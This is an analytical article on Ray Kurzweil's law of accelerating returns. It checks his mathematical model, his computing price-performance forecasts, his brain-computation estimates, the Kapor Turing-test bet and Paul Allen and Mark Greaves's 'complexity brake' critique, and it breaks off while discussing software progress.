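# Ray Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns and Paul Allen's complexity brake

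## The law of accelerating returns and its mathematics

The law of accelerating returns is a claim by Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist, that technology improves exponentially because each generation of tools helps people build the next. Since 1999 Kurzweil has used it to argue that computers will match human intelligence by 2029. In October 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves objected in *MIT Technology Review*. They argued that this would take new software as well as faster hardware, and that writing the software would require a scientific understanding of cognition, which gets harder to gain as it deepens. They called this growing difficulty the complexity brake. Kurzweil replied in the same magazine a week later.

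### Exponential growth, S-curves and Moore's law

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor over equal periods. Thirty steps of one metre cover thirty metres, while thirty doublings turn one metre into about a billion. On a logarithmic graph, where each mark on the vertical axis is ten times the one below it, exponential growth appears as a straight line. If the growth rate itself grows exponentially, growth is double exponential and the line curves upward even on a logarithmic graph.

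An S-curve starts like an exponential and then levels off at a limit, as when rabbits multiply in a new habitat until food runs short. Much of the dispute over Kurzweil's law arises because the two curves are nearly impossible to tell apart early on.

Moore's law is the best-known exponential trend in technology. Gordon Moore, later chairman of Intel, observed that the number of transistors on an integrated circuit was doubling at regular intervals, and in 1975 he put the interval at two years. Kurzweil finds transistor counts too narrow and prefers price-performance, the number of calculations per second that a fixed, inflation-adjusted sum of money buys. That measure also reflects improvements in chip design, and it applies to machines built before the transistor.

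### What the law states

Kurzweil's essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) treats biology and technology as one evolutionary process in which each stage uses methods produced by the last. DNA gave living things a way to record successful experiments, and engineers now use computers to design new computers. Kurzweil argues that this feedback makes the rate of progress rise exponentially. Investment creates a second feedback loop because people spend more on improving a technology as it becomes more cost-effective, so the rate of growth also increases.

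The last part of the law deals with limits. Kurzweil calls a single technical approach a paradigm, and he accepts that every paradigm follows an S-curve. In his account, the whole process stays exponential because a new paradigm takes over as the old one flattens. Kurzweil (2004) writes in *Kurzweil's Law* that when a paradigm matures, research money moves to possible successors, one of which is usually already in use in some niche. For example, engineers in the 1950s kept shrinking vacuum tubes until they could not make them any smaller and still hold a vacuum. By about 1960, transistors had a strong market in portable radios.

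Kurzweil counts five paradigms in computing: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, discrete transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law describes only the fifth. He plotted the speed per dollar of 49 machines from across the twentieth century, and the line curved upward even on a logarithmic graph. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by the time he wrote.

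Kurzweil also makes a much wider claim, that the overall rate of technical progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century will bring 20,000 years of progress at the year-2000 rate. Treating each decade as if it ran entirely at the rate reached at its end gives roughly that figure (10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024) ≈ 20,500), while smooth doubling gives about 14,800 years. A much larger problem than this difference is that nobody has a unit for "progress" in general. The law is best tested on price-performance because that does have a unit.

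### The model and its slip

The essay's mathematical model follows two quantities through time t. V is the computing power that a unit of money buys, and W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that power is proportional to knowledge, and that computing adds to knowledge in proportion to its power:

V = C1·W

W = C2·∫V dt

Differentiating the second line and substituting the first gives dW/dt = C1·C2·W. Because W grows at a rate proportional to its size, it grows exponentially, as W = W₀·exp(C1·C2·t). V also grows exponentially because it is a fixed multiple of W. The doubling time is constant, and Kurzweil calls this pattern a "regular Moore's Law".

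His 49 machines, however, had shortened their doubling time. He therefore added N, the money spent on computation, and let it grow at an exponential rate of its own, N = N₀·exp(g·t). Knowledge now grows with the total amount of computing, N·V. Writing k for C1·C2:

dW/dt = k·N·W

The growth rate of knowledge is now k·N, which is itself growing exponentially. Integrating gives

W = W₀·exp[(k·N₀/g)·(exp(g·t) − 1)]

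and this, with one exponential inside another, is a true double exponential.

In 2001, Kurzweil published a different solution, V = Ca·(Cb^(Cc·t))^(Cd·t), which he called a double exponential. But raising a power to a power multiplies the exponents, so the expression equals Ca·Cb^(Cc·Cd·t²), whose exponent is quadratic in t rather than exponential. The growth rate therefore rises linearly, which would be correct only if spending rose by the same amount each year, contrary to Kurzweil's own assumption. Sandberg (2009) repeated the mistake in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, giving the solution as exp(Ct²) and calling it double exponential, although Kurzweil had by then published the correct form in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*.

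It is unclear how far the model supports the law, because its behaviour depends heavily on its assumptions. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec had earlier assumed that each addition to knowledge multiplies computing power, so that V = exp(W). Under that assumption, people working at a steady pace produce an ordinary Moore's law, but computers that do the research themselves reach infinite power at a finite date. Kurzweil's version avoids this partly because he assumes that spending grows on a fixed schedule. Sandberg sees no clear reason for that assumption. If better technology enriched the economy and so raised spending in proportion to W, the equation would become dW/dt ∝ W², and W would also reach infinity in finite time.

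In his appendix, Kurzweil answers that infinite knowledge is hard to imagine in a world of finite matter and energy, and that the data look like a double exponential. He adds a second derivation, in which the value of a network grows somewhat faster than its size, so that dW/dt = W + W·ln W. The solution, W = exp(e^t − 1), is also a double exponential. Both answers are reasonable, but they mean that he chose the equations to fit the curve. The model shows that feedback could produce such growth, but it is not independent evidence that feedback did. It also has no term for discoveries that require more effort as they accumulate, an omission Allen and Greaves later pointed out.

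### The fitted curve against real chips

The slip in the algebra does no harm to Kurzweil's dates, because they match a separate curve that he fitted to the machines:

calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6·3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

This formula is a real double exponential, whose growth rate multiplies by 3.4 every century. It gives about one calculation a day for 1900, one a second for 1950, and 2.5 × 10⁹ a second for 2000. It reaches 10¹⁶ a second, one of Kurzweil's estimates for the human brain, in 2023, and 10¹⁷ in 2026. The doubling time falls from about four years in 1900 to fourteen months in 2000 and less than eleven months now.

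While promoting his 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, Kurzweil gave two figures for recent price-performance. In Science Friday's *'The Singularity Is Nearer,' Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), he gave 135 billion calculations per second per dollar, and in *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*, he gave half a trillion. The figures refer to different machines. The price-performance chart in Bessemer Venture Partners' *AI escape velocity* runs from 1939 to 2023 and ends with a Google computer at 130 billion. In a talk transcribed by The Singju Post, Kurzweil adds that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, has since released a chip that reaches half a trillion.

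Google's machine is most likely the TPU v5e, its 2023 AI chip, which performs 393 trillion eight-bit operations a second. Google does not sell the chip, so any price is an estimate, but a price of about $3,000 would give 130 billion operations a second per dollar. Nvidia's is most likely the Blackwell chip announced in March 2024. Half a trillion per dollar fits its advertised speed with four-bit numbers, which applies only when half of the numbers are zeros that the chip can skip.

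A chip can perform roughly twice as many operations per second when each number has half as many bits, so counting operations alone overstates the improvement in newer chips. *Chip performance per dollar*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, corrects for this by multiplying operations per second by the number of bits in each. Epoch AI puts the average AI chip sold in early 2023 at 5.6 × 10¹¹ bit-operations per second per dollar, and the average at the end of 2025 at 1.4 × 10¹², which is equivalent to 175 billion eight-bit operations. The best value in its data is Google's TPU v6e, at 450 billion on the same basis, though Epoch AI prices it at what Google pays to have it made.

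The table converts each figure to $1,000 in 2000 dollars, assuming the 2001 curve uses dollars of about that year. US consumer prices have risen by nearly 90% since then, so the conversion helps Kurzweil a little.

| Machine | Source | Reported, per dollar | Per $1,000 of 2000 money | Fitted curve | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google computer, 2023 | Bessemer Venture Partners | 1.3 × 10¹¹ | 2.3 × 10¹⁴ | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ | about 50-fold |
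| Nvidia chip, 2024 | The Singju Post | 5 × 10¹¹ | 9 × 10¹⁴ | 2.3 × 10¹⁶ | about 25-fold |
| Average AI chip, end of 2025 (8-bit) | Epoch AI | 1.75 × 10¹¹ | 3.3 × 10¹⁴ | 1.1 × 10¹⁷ | about 330-fold |
| TPU v6e, end of 2025 (8-bit) | Epoch AI | 4.5 × 10¹¹ | 8.5 × 10¹⁴ | 1.1 × 10¹⁷ | about 130-fold |

Kurzweil wrote that from 2000 onward his projection counts the simple calculations that imitate connections between neurons, which he estimated to be at least 100 times cheaper than ordinary ones. He did not explain how one smooth curve could include this change of unit. Dividing the curve by 100 to adjust for it gives a forecast for ordinary arithmetic. The AMD RX 7600, a cheap graphics card from 2023 that performs about 21.5 trillion 32-bit operations a second for $270, falls almost exactly on the adjusted curve. The adjustment is less justified for AI chips, because they are the specialised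 neural-network hardware Kurzweil had in mind and their operation counts already include much of the saving. The shortfall in the table is therefore the fair measure for them, and the average chip at the end of 2025 is at the level the original curve reached in 2018.

The gap is also widening. Epoch AI measures growth of 49% a year since 2023, a doubling every 1.7 years, while the curve now more than doubles every year. The average chip's shortfall grew about fourfold over the three years that Epoch AI covers.

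By 2024 Kurzweil was describing a different trend. Price-performance, he told Science Friday, is "an absolutely straight line on a logarithmic graph". That is a plain exponential, and the essay of 2001 had made a point of saying that the line was not straight. The newer chart starts in 1939, so it leaves out the slow early decades that gave the older one much of its bend. From 0.000007 calculations per second per dollar in 1939 to half a trillion in 2024 is 56 doublings in 85 years, or one every year and a half. (In the same interview he said that computing in the cloud gets twice as fast every year for the same money, which his own chart does not support.)

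The straight line fits the recent data far better than the curve. A doubling every year and a half means growth of 58% a year, inside Epoch AI's range of 36% to 66%. Progress has been less steady than Kurzweil suggests, though. AI Impacts' *Recent trend in the cost of computing* found a doubling time of 3.7 years in the period up to early 2017. Replacing the curve with a straight line also delays the more distant forecasts. In 2005 Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy the computing power of all human brains together, 10²⁶ calculations per second, around 2049. Extending the straight line from the Nvidia chip moves that date to about 2080.

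The double exponential still has defenders. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* (2023), a forum post, argues that a measurement over a few years captures only one paradigm as its growth slows, and that anyone who predicted plain exponential growth in the past century was wrong. The warning about short series is fair, but a chip designer who replied to the post found in a longer series that a hundredfold gain took six years from 1997, then nine, then eleven. Under double exponential growth, each hundredfold gain should take less time than the last.

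### Objections to the law itself

Kurzweil's broadest evidence for acceleration is a list of milestones, from the first cells to the World Wide Web, each of which followed its predecessor sooner than the one before. He may have picked milestones that fit the pattern, or people may simply remember recent events in finer detail. Kurzweil responded to these objections by plotting fifteen lists from different sources. The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis had collected fourteen of them, and he rejected this use of them in *The Singularity Myth* (2006). One of the fourteen consisted of Modis's own guesses, and another had reached him without dates, which he filled in himself. The other twelve had influenced both the guesses and the dates. Kurzweil's fifteenth list was an average of thirteen of the others. Together, the lists are very weak evidence for a law of nature.

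In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis later tried to use the same data as a test. He calculates that exponential growth should have brought new milestones of cosmic importance in 2008, 2015 and 2018. He sees none, and his own S-curve puts the next one at about 2033. But the result depends on what counts as a milestone, and someone who counted the arrival of deep learning would score the test differently.

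*Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* makes a similar complaint about the choice of technologies, arguing that Kurzweil leaves out many that have not followed the law. In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil says the law covers all technology but can be measured precisely in information technologies, such as computing, communications and DNA sequencing. If the measurable technologies were also the fastest growing, they cannot show that the law holds for the rest.

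Modis's main objection is that nature contains no lasting exponentials. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, starts from the logistic function, the standard formula for an S-curve:

X(t) = M / (1 + exp(−α·(t − t₀)))

Here M is the ceiling, t₀ the midpoint and α the steepness. Growth depends both on how much has already happened and on how much room remains. Long before the midpoint, the formula behaves like an exponential, and the two differ clearly, by 15%, only when growth has reached 13% of the ceiling. Modis looked at American oil production, world population and transistor counts, and concluded that a trend already large enough to change society can rise at most a further fourteenfold. He thinks the double exponential is even less real. He says it appears only because Kurzweil divides rising performance by falling price, and the ratio of two S-curves need not be an S-curve.

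Kurzweil grants that each paradigm follows an S-curve and that the whole process will eventually saturate, but he places that limit, set by how much computing matter and energy can support, beyond this century. He argues that new paradigms will keep arriving until then. Modis replies that a chain of S-curves together forms a larger S-curve, which also saturates. In *There will be no singularity extended* (2011), he adds that slow periods separate successive curves.

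In 2012, Modis set the limit on remaining growth at a factor of fourteen, which has proved too low. Epoch AI finds that Nvidia's GB300 gives 37 times the performance per dollar of the P100, a chip launched in 2016. Modis's method was flawed because he measured the remaining growth from the "knee", the point where an exponential starts to look explosive, even though he had shown that an exponential has no knee and that the apparent one moves with the scale of the graph. He was still right that a record of exponential growth doesn't indicate how far off the ceiling is, so Kurzweil's confidence about that has to come from physics and the hope of new paradigms.

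That hope is also his reply to those who expect progress to stop with Moore's law. In 2001 he agreed that transistors would stop shrinking by 2019 at the latest, but said that a sixth paradigm of three-dimensional circuits, perhaps built from carbon nanotubes, would then take over. Price-performance did keep rising after 2019, as he forecast, but the sixth paradigm has not taken over. The chips in Epoch AI's data are still silicon integrated circuits, the fifth paradigm, and much of their speed comes from specialised design and lower-precision arithmetic. The case for a successor therefore still rests on computing's four earlier changes of paradigm, between the 1890s and the 1960s.

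## How Kurzweil gets from computing power to human-level AI in 2029

Kurzweil estimates how many calculations per second (cps) the human brain performs, finds the year when $1,000 will buy that much computing, and then allows time for the software. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) puts the hardware around 2020 and the software about a decade later. Since *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he has said that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. In this test, judges hold typed conversations with people and a machine and try to tell them apart.

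### Estimating the brain's speed

In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil multiplied three round numbers:

10¹¹ neurons × 10³ connections per neuron × 200 calculations per second per connection = 2 × 10¹⁶ cps

Kurzweil's multiplication is correct, but the answer depends on what counts as a calculation. He assumes that the brain computes mainly in the connections between neurons, and that each connection does one simple operation at a time. In *Brain limits*, Merkle gets 10¹⁶ by assuming ten times as many connections, each working at a twentieth of the speed. The two totals are close partly by luck, because the inputs differ more than the totals do.

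By 2005 Kurzweil preferred a different method, based on programs engineers had written to do the job of a small brain region without copying its neurons. He took the computation each program needed and scaled it up to the whole brain. Hans Moravec had estimated that matching the image processing in the retina takes a billion instructions per second. The brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as that tissue, which gives roughly 10¹⁴ for the whole brain. A program for locating sounds also led to about 10¹⁴, and a simulated piece of the cerebellum, a region that helps control movement, led to 10¹⁵. Kurzweil then adopted 10¹⁶ to be cautious. He thought copying a particular person's mind might need a model of each neuron, which would take about 10¹⁹.

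This method assumes that the rest of the brain needs about as much computation, for its size, as the parts engineers had already imitated. Those parts do unusually well-defined work, and nobody had imitated the regions behind planning or language. The agreement between the three results is therefore weaker support than it appears.

Kurzweil lowers the figure again, to 10¹⁴, in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), according to *Will our children become cyborgs?* (2024), a reader's review. That is the bottom of his 2005 range, so he could have reached it by dropping his hundredfold safety margin, without any new finding about the brain. According to the same review, he tells anyone who thinks 10¹⁴ is too low that enough computing power to simulate the proteins in every neuron will follow soon afterwards. Others put the requirement much higher. Dettmers (2015) compared the processing inside neurons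 with artificial neural networks and concluded that a singularity this century is unlikely.

### When $1,000 buys a brain

The hardware dates have changed less than the estimates. According to the publisher's description of the 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, reproduced by Port Book and News, computers would exceed the brain's memory and computing power by 2020. In 2001 Kurzweil gave two dates for a $1,000 machine to match a human brain, "around 2020" in the text and 2023 in the list that accompanies his fitted curve. The curve supports the later date. However, the same essay forecasts that $1,000 would match a village of about a thousand brains by 2030, while the curve gives about 140 brains for that year.

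In 2005, Kurzweil projected that computers would reach 10¹⁶ calculations per second in 2025. He moved the date up to about 2020 by counting on chips built for one repetitive task and on the idle time of internet-connected computers.

The table converts each estimate to dollars at 135 billion cps per dollar, the figure Kurzweil gave for 2023 hardware. The last column assumes that price-performance doubles every 18 months after 2023.

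| Kurzweil's work | Brain estimate (cps) | His date for $1,000 | Cost in 2023 | When $1,000 would buy it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 book | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 2020 | $148,000 | 2034 |
| 2001 essay | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 2020 or 2023 | $148,000 | 2034 |
| 2005 book | 10¹⁶ | 2020 to 2025 | $74,000 | 2032 |
| 2024 book, as reported | 10¹⁴ | – | $740 | 2022 |

A $1,000 computer that matches the human brain is more than a decade late by Kurzweil's original estimate of the brain's computing power. It arrived nearly on schedule by his newest estimate, but only because he had cut the estimate by a factor of 200.

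Kurzweil has always said that such differences matter little. In 2001 he wrote that errors of several orders of magnitude would shift the forecast by "a relatively small number of years". In 2005 he wrote that the singularity would come about eight years later if his estimate was a thousand times too low, and about 21 years later if it was a billion times too low. Those delays assume that price-performance doubles every ten months or less. If it doubles every 18 months, the delays become 15 and 45 years.

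A factor of 200 is 7.6 doublings, which take about 11 years. If the original estimate were right, and the software still needed a decade after the $1,000 machine, human-level AI would come in the mid-2040s instead of 2029.

A better defence of Kurzweil is that $1,000 is an arbitrary price. A company that wanted a human-level machine would pay $148,000 for the hardware. Kurzweil expected a supercomputer to pass his original estimate of the brain's computing power by 2010, and China's Tianhe-2 did so on the standard benchmark in 2013. If his figure is roughly right, large organisations have had enough computing power to match a brain for over a decade, and the forecast depends on the software.

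### Two routes to the software

Kurzweil argues that human-level AI requires the right software as well as fast hardware. In the 2001 essay, he calls the hardware "a necessary but not sufficient condition" and the software "even more salient". In Edge's *The Singularity*, he says that many people already accept the hardware forecast and that the software is more controversial.

Kurzweil found copying the brain the most compelling route. Researchers would freeze a brain, slice it thinly and record every neuron and connection. Scanners outside the skull would improve until they could record the same detail in living people. He thought the most practical method would be to send billions of robots the size of blood cells through the brain's capillaries. But he expected those robots by 2030, a year too late for his 2029 forecast, which therefore has to rely on the cruder methods.

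Brain scanning produces data that researchers still have to interpret. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs the 2005 book's argument that they would do so in time. Kurzweil argued that understanding of the brain should grow exponentially because scanner resolution was doubling every year, databases of brain measurements were doubling about as fast, and working models followed soon after the data. AI Impacts objects that he never compares this growth with progress in hardware or converts it into years. The decade he allows for software is therefore closer to a judgement than a calculation. He also measures progress in scanners and databases, which can double without a matching increase in understanding of the brain.

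The other route was to train neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting the strengths of connections between simple units. Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that these networks, combined with other methods, would learn to understand written documents by the second decade of the century. People could then have them read "all of the world's literature". Today's large language models use much the same approach, learning from enormous collections of text.

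In *The Singularity is Nearer*, Kurzweil explains why he thinks this approach beat the older one, in which programmers wrote down an expert's rules by hand. Because rules interact, any of the 2ⁿ − 1 possible combinations of n rules might produce a mistake. Ten rules therefore have 1,023 possible points of failure, and twenty have more than a million. He calls the result a "complexity ceiling". MYCIN, a 1970s program that diagnosed infections, did as well as doctors in its narrow field, but correcting one error in such rule-based systems tended to create others.

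A neural network avoids much of this because nobody writes the rules. It starts with random connection strengths, and training strengthens the ones that lead to correct answers. Kurzweil reports that a network can exceed 90% accuracy even when only 60% of its training labels are right, because random errors tend to cancel out. The idea dates from the 1950s and 1960s, but networks with many layers needed more data and computation than researchers had. By his figures, computing power per dollar rose 2.8 billion-fold between 1969 and 2016.

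This history strengthens his case in one respect. The 2005 argument treated software as a separate problem for people to solve after the hardware arrived. If machines can learn most of what they need, cheap computation also helps produce the software.

It also makes the brain estimate less useful. The estimate is of the speed needed to run a mind, but a network must first be trained. A brain working at 2 × 10¹⁶ cps for thirty years performs about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations, and one working at 10¹⁴ cps performs about 10²³. Those totals would be a fair guide to the computation needed for training only if machines learned as efficiently as people do, and Kurzweil's hardware argument gives no reason to expect that.

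### Why the singularity comes in 2045

Kurzweil dates the singularity 16 years after human-level AI, and he derives it separately. The calculation, from the 2005 book, compares all the computing hardware made in a year with all human brains. He expected $1,000 to buy 10¹⁷ cps in the early 2030s, and the world to be spending $1 trillion a year on computation by then. That much money buys a billion $1,000 machines:

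10⁹ × 10¹⁷ = 10²⁶ cps

Ten billion people with brains of 10¹⁶ cps have the same total, 10²⁶ cps. Kurzweil did not consider this a large enough change to be the singularity. He calculated that by the mid-2040s, $1,000 alone would buy 10²⁶ cps and a year's production would reach 10³⁵ cps, a billion times the capacity of humanity, so he dated the singularity to 2045.

AI Impacts asks why the threshold should be a billion. Machines equal to the whole human race would surely be disruptive already, and the argument contains no reason why a ratio of one is too small. AI Impacts also notes that Kurzweil counts the hardware made each year when he should count the total in use, though this probably makes little difference.

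The growth rate matters a great deal. Even Kurzweil's fitted curve does not reach 10²⁶ cps per $1,000 until about 2049. If price-performance instead doubles every 18 months from the half-trillion cps per dollar he reported for 2024, $1,000 will buy about 8 × 10¹⁸ cps in 2045. At the spending he assumed, the hardware bought in a year would have about 80 times the capacity of all human brains, or 8,000 times on the lower brain estimate. Either would be an enormous change, but far less than a billionfold.

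In *The Singularity is Nearer*, Kurzweil keeps his date for the singularity but describes it as the point when people have expanded their intelligence millions of times by merging with AI. He expects devices to begin connecting the brain's outer layer, the neocortex, to computers in the cloud during the 2030s. This also requires medical technology that the hardware trend cannot supply. The 2029 forecast does not depend on any of this, so Kurzweil could be right about human-level AI and wrong about the singularity.

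### What would count as success

The clearest test of the 2029 date is a bet Kurzweil made in 2002 with Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus. Kapor bet that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, and Kurzweil bet that one would. Kapor and Kurzweil (2002), in *Bet 1*, set the stake at $20,000, which goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does.

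Alan Turing left most details of his test open, so the two men wrote their own rules, which Kurzweil (2002) sets out in *A wager on the Turing test*. Three judges each interview the same four candidates, one computer and three people, by text message. Each interview lasts two hours, so a trial takes 24 hours of conversation. All four candidates may invent a life history. Each judge then decides whether each candidate is human or machine, and ranks the four from least to most human. To pass, the computer must convince at least two judges that it is human, and its median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the three people.

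Even a machine indistinguishable from a person could easily fail under the ranking rule. It would be as likely as each of the other three candidates to finish in any given position, so without ties it would come in the top two only half the time. Ties count in its favour, which raises the odds somewhat. A session contains at least three trials, but the rules do not say whether one pass is enough. A committee of three, with one member for each side and a neutral third, would have to decide.

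Kurzweil has held to the strict version of the Turing test. The organisers of a 2014 contest announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the test. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that Kurzweil rejected the claim and published a transcript of his own conversation with the chatbot. He expected many doubtful claims before a real pass.

The best experiment so far is much more serious than that contest. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers. In each of 1,023 games, an interrogator spent five minutes messaging a person and a machine at the same time, then chose which one was human. A machine indistinguishable from people would win half its games.

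Interrogators chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human, over the actual person, 73% of the time. They chose Meta's LLaMa-3.1 56% of the time. Both models were told to play a shy young person who knew internet culture and used slang. With only a basic instruction to seem human, they were chosen 36% and 38% of the time, respectively. ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, was chosen 23% of the time, which shows that most interrogators could spot a weak machine.

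This result meets Turing's original description, but it doesn't settle the bet. Each game had a median of eight messages, and interrogators split five minutes between two conversations, whereas the Kapor rules give judges two hours with each candidate. Most interrogators made small talk, and only 12% of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning. Interrogators did best when they said something bizarre or told the machine to ignore its instructions, and a judge with two hours could try many such tricks. Jones and Bergen suggest longer tests, expert judges and rewards for correct answers. In September 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) gave an 85% chance that a machine will pass the Kapor version in time.

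Kurzweil's other, broader standard is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as "AI that can perform any cognitive task an educated human can." He gave this definition in a June 2024 email to the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, correcting the impression from an interview that he had postponed his forecast. In the email, which Marcus (2024) published, Kurzweil says he still expects AGI by 2029, but that matching the best human poets is a higher bar and might take longer.

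A machine could meet either standard without meeting the other. It might chat like a person for two hours but be unable to run a research project for six months, or it might do every educated person's job but fail the Turing test because it knew too much. Kurzweil accepts the second possibility and says a machine will have to hide many of its abilities to pass. Jones and Bergen found some evidence for this, since interrogators who judged a witness to be human because it didn't know something were unusually likely to be right. The AGI definition is closer to what people usually mean by human-level AI, but it has no judges, rules or agreed list of tasks, so only the bet is likely to produce a clear winner.

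### His record as a forecaster

Kurzweil often points to his past accuracy. In 2010 he graded 147 predictions for 2009 from *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and called 115 entirely correct and another 12 essentially correct, a success rate of 86%. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, asked volunteers to grade the book's predictions for the same year. In 2013 he reported that they had judged fewer than half to be true or weakly true. He repeated the exercise in 2020 with the predictions for 2019, and the volunteers judged more than half to be false.

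Some of the gap comes from vague wording, which leaves room for generous grading, and Kurzweil graded his own predictions. The drop between 2009 and 2019 is more informative, because it shows that the same book's predictions were less accurate at twenty years than at ten, and 2029 is thirty years after its publication. Still, many of the failed predictions were about how soon people would adopt particular products, and a forecaster can be wrong about that but right about what machines will be able to do.

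## Allen and Greaves's complexity brake and Kurzweil's reply

Paul Allen had funded brain research for eight years when he wrote about Kurzweil's forecast. In September 2003 he committed $100 million to found the Allen Institute for Brain Science in Seattle. Its first project was an atlas showing where each gene is active in the mouse brain. Its scientists finished the atlas in about three years, according to Connecticut Public's *After Paul Allen Co-Founded Microsoft, He Changed Brain Science Forever* (2018). GeekWire reports that maps of the human brain followed from 2010. Allen's co-author, Mark Greaves, was a computer scientist at Vulcan, Allen's investment company.

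### The argument of 2011

Allen and Greaves (2011), in *The Singularity Isn't Near*, accept that machines may one day outrun all human abilities, which is what they mean by the singularity, but they expect it to be "a very long time coming". Their argument runs roughly as follows, in a reconstruction close to that of AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*:

1. Faster hardware only runs today's software faster, so human-level AI also needs far more capable software.
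2. To get that software, people must understand the brain in detail, copy a brain into a computer, or build something equivalent from scratch.
3. All three routes depend on basic discoveries about cognition, and researchers are not making such discoveries at an exponentially growing rate.
4. Without a massive acceleration, the discoveries will not come by 2045.
5. Therefore the singularity will not come by 2045.

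The argument depends mostly on its third step. Allen and Greaves support this step partly with the history of science, in which slow laboratory work alternates with unpredictable flashes of insight. One of their examples is neuroplasticity, the brain's ability to reorganise itself, which made researchers rethink ideas they had considered settled.

Allen and Greaves also argue that a "complexity brake" should slow scientific understanding. As scientists study a natural system more deeply, they need more specialised knowledge to describe it and have to keep extending their theories in more complex ways. A computer has billions of identical transistors in regular arrays, but Allen and Greaves write that evolution and environment have refined every circuit in the brain individually, so the closer researchers look, the more variation they find. They think researchers will eventually stop finding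 more, because a brain has a finite number of neurons, but not soon.

Such a brake cancels out exponential progress only if the difficulty grows fast enough. The neurologist Steven Novella (2010) had made a similar point a year earlier in *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity*, suggesting with purely illustrative numbers that in some fields each 1% improvement may be ten times harder than the last. If research tools doubled in power every year, each step would then take about 3.3 years, because a tenfold increase is 3.3 doublings. Progress would be linear even though the tools improved exponentially. But if the difficulty rose by a fixed amount at each step, progress would still be exponential, at about half the rate of the tools. Allen and Greaves do not estimate how quickly brain science gets harder, so nobody can calculate a date from their argument.

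Not every science gets harder in this way, either. In *The Complexity Brake*, the economist Arnold Kling sees the same slowdown in cancer research and macroeconomics, but one of his readers replied that the world was hopelessly complex until Newton simplified it. Allen and Greaves accept that powerful new theories may emerge, but say that nobody can predict when. This unpredictability is a good objection to forecasting a particular year, but a weaker reason to expect a long wait, since a breakthrough could also come early.

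Allen and Greaves argue that copying a brain would not avoid the problem. Even with a map of every neuron, a programmer would still need to know how the neurons work together, just as a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy is not enough to simulate its flight without knowing how the parts interact.

Allen and Greaves had little more hope for AI research. They considered the recent victory of IBM's Watson over two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* a real success, but thought AI programs were narrow and brittle. A chess program could not use its skill in other games, and a medical program with detailed knowledge of the body could not work out that a tightrope walker must have good balance. They thought general intelligence would require many more discoveries and probably new ways of doing research, and that people at the end of the century would still be wondering whether the singularity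 was near.

AI Impacts finds too little support in the article to settle the matter. Allen and Greaves argue that progress is slow and that much work remains, but they measure neither the rate of progress nor the amount of work left, so they do not show that researchers will miss a particular date.

Allen and Greaves attack Kurzweil's 2045 date for the singularity, but their argument counts more strongly against his 2029 date for human-level AI, which requires the software they consider out of reach. If they are right that this software will not exist by 2045, it will not exist by 2029 either. Human-level AI in 2029 would refute their account of the software, but it would not guarantee a singularity by 2045.

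### Physical laws and expired trends

Kurzweil (2011) replied in *Kurzweil Responds* on 19 October 2011. He complains that Allen seems not to have read *The Singularity Is Near*, since Allen cites only the 2001 essay, and says the book already answered these criticisms. He then responds to Allen's points in turn.

Allen and Greaves wrote that the law of accelerating returns is not a physical law. Kurzweil replies that many scientific laws describe the combined effect of a large number of unpredictable events. Nobody can predict the path of one gas molecule, but thermodynamics predicts the behaviour of the whole gas very precisely. In the same way, he says, individual technology projects are unpredictable while overall price-performance follows a smooth path.

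Kurzweil is right that a law can be statistical, but the comparison with gases makes his own law look more reliable than it is. A litre of air holds more than 10²² molecules that move almost independently, so their random differences cancel out. Technology projects are far fewer, and they depend on one another, so a shortage of money or a problem in chip manufacturing can slow many of them at once. Physicists can derive the gas laws from the mechanics of molecules and work out when those laws will fail, whereas Kurzweil has a curve fitted to past machines. Even a perfectly smooth trend in price-performance would not measure progress in understanding cognition.

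Kurzweil answers the remark that such laws "work until they don't" by saying that Allen has confused a paradigm with the longer trend. Vacuum tubes stopped shrinking, for example, but price-performance kept rising. *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), a blog post that takes Allen's side, accuses Kurzweil of reasoning that because people have solved hard problems before, they will solve every future one.

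That criticism is a little unfair, because Kurzweil does explain why a successor technology tends to appear. His reply reasonably defends the hardware trend, but Allen and Greaves had already accepted that hardware can improve very quickly once the science behind it is sound. Their doubt was about software, and in 2011 no method was known to lead to general intelligence.

### Whether software improves exponentially

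On software, Kurzweil quotes *Designing a Digital Future*, a December 2010 report by the US president's council of science and technology advisers. It contains an example from Martin Grötschel, a German expert in optimisation, who considered a production-planning problem in linear programming. This method finds the best plan when the goal and the constraints are all linear equations or inequalities. The problem would have taken 82 years to solve with the computers and algorithms of 1988, but took about one minute in 2003.

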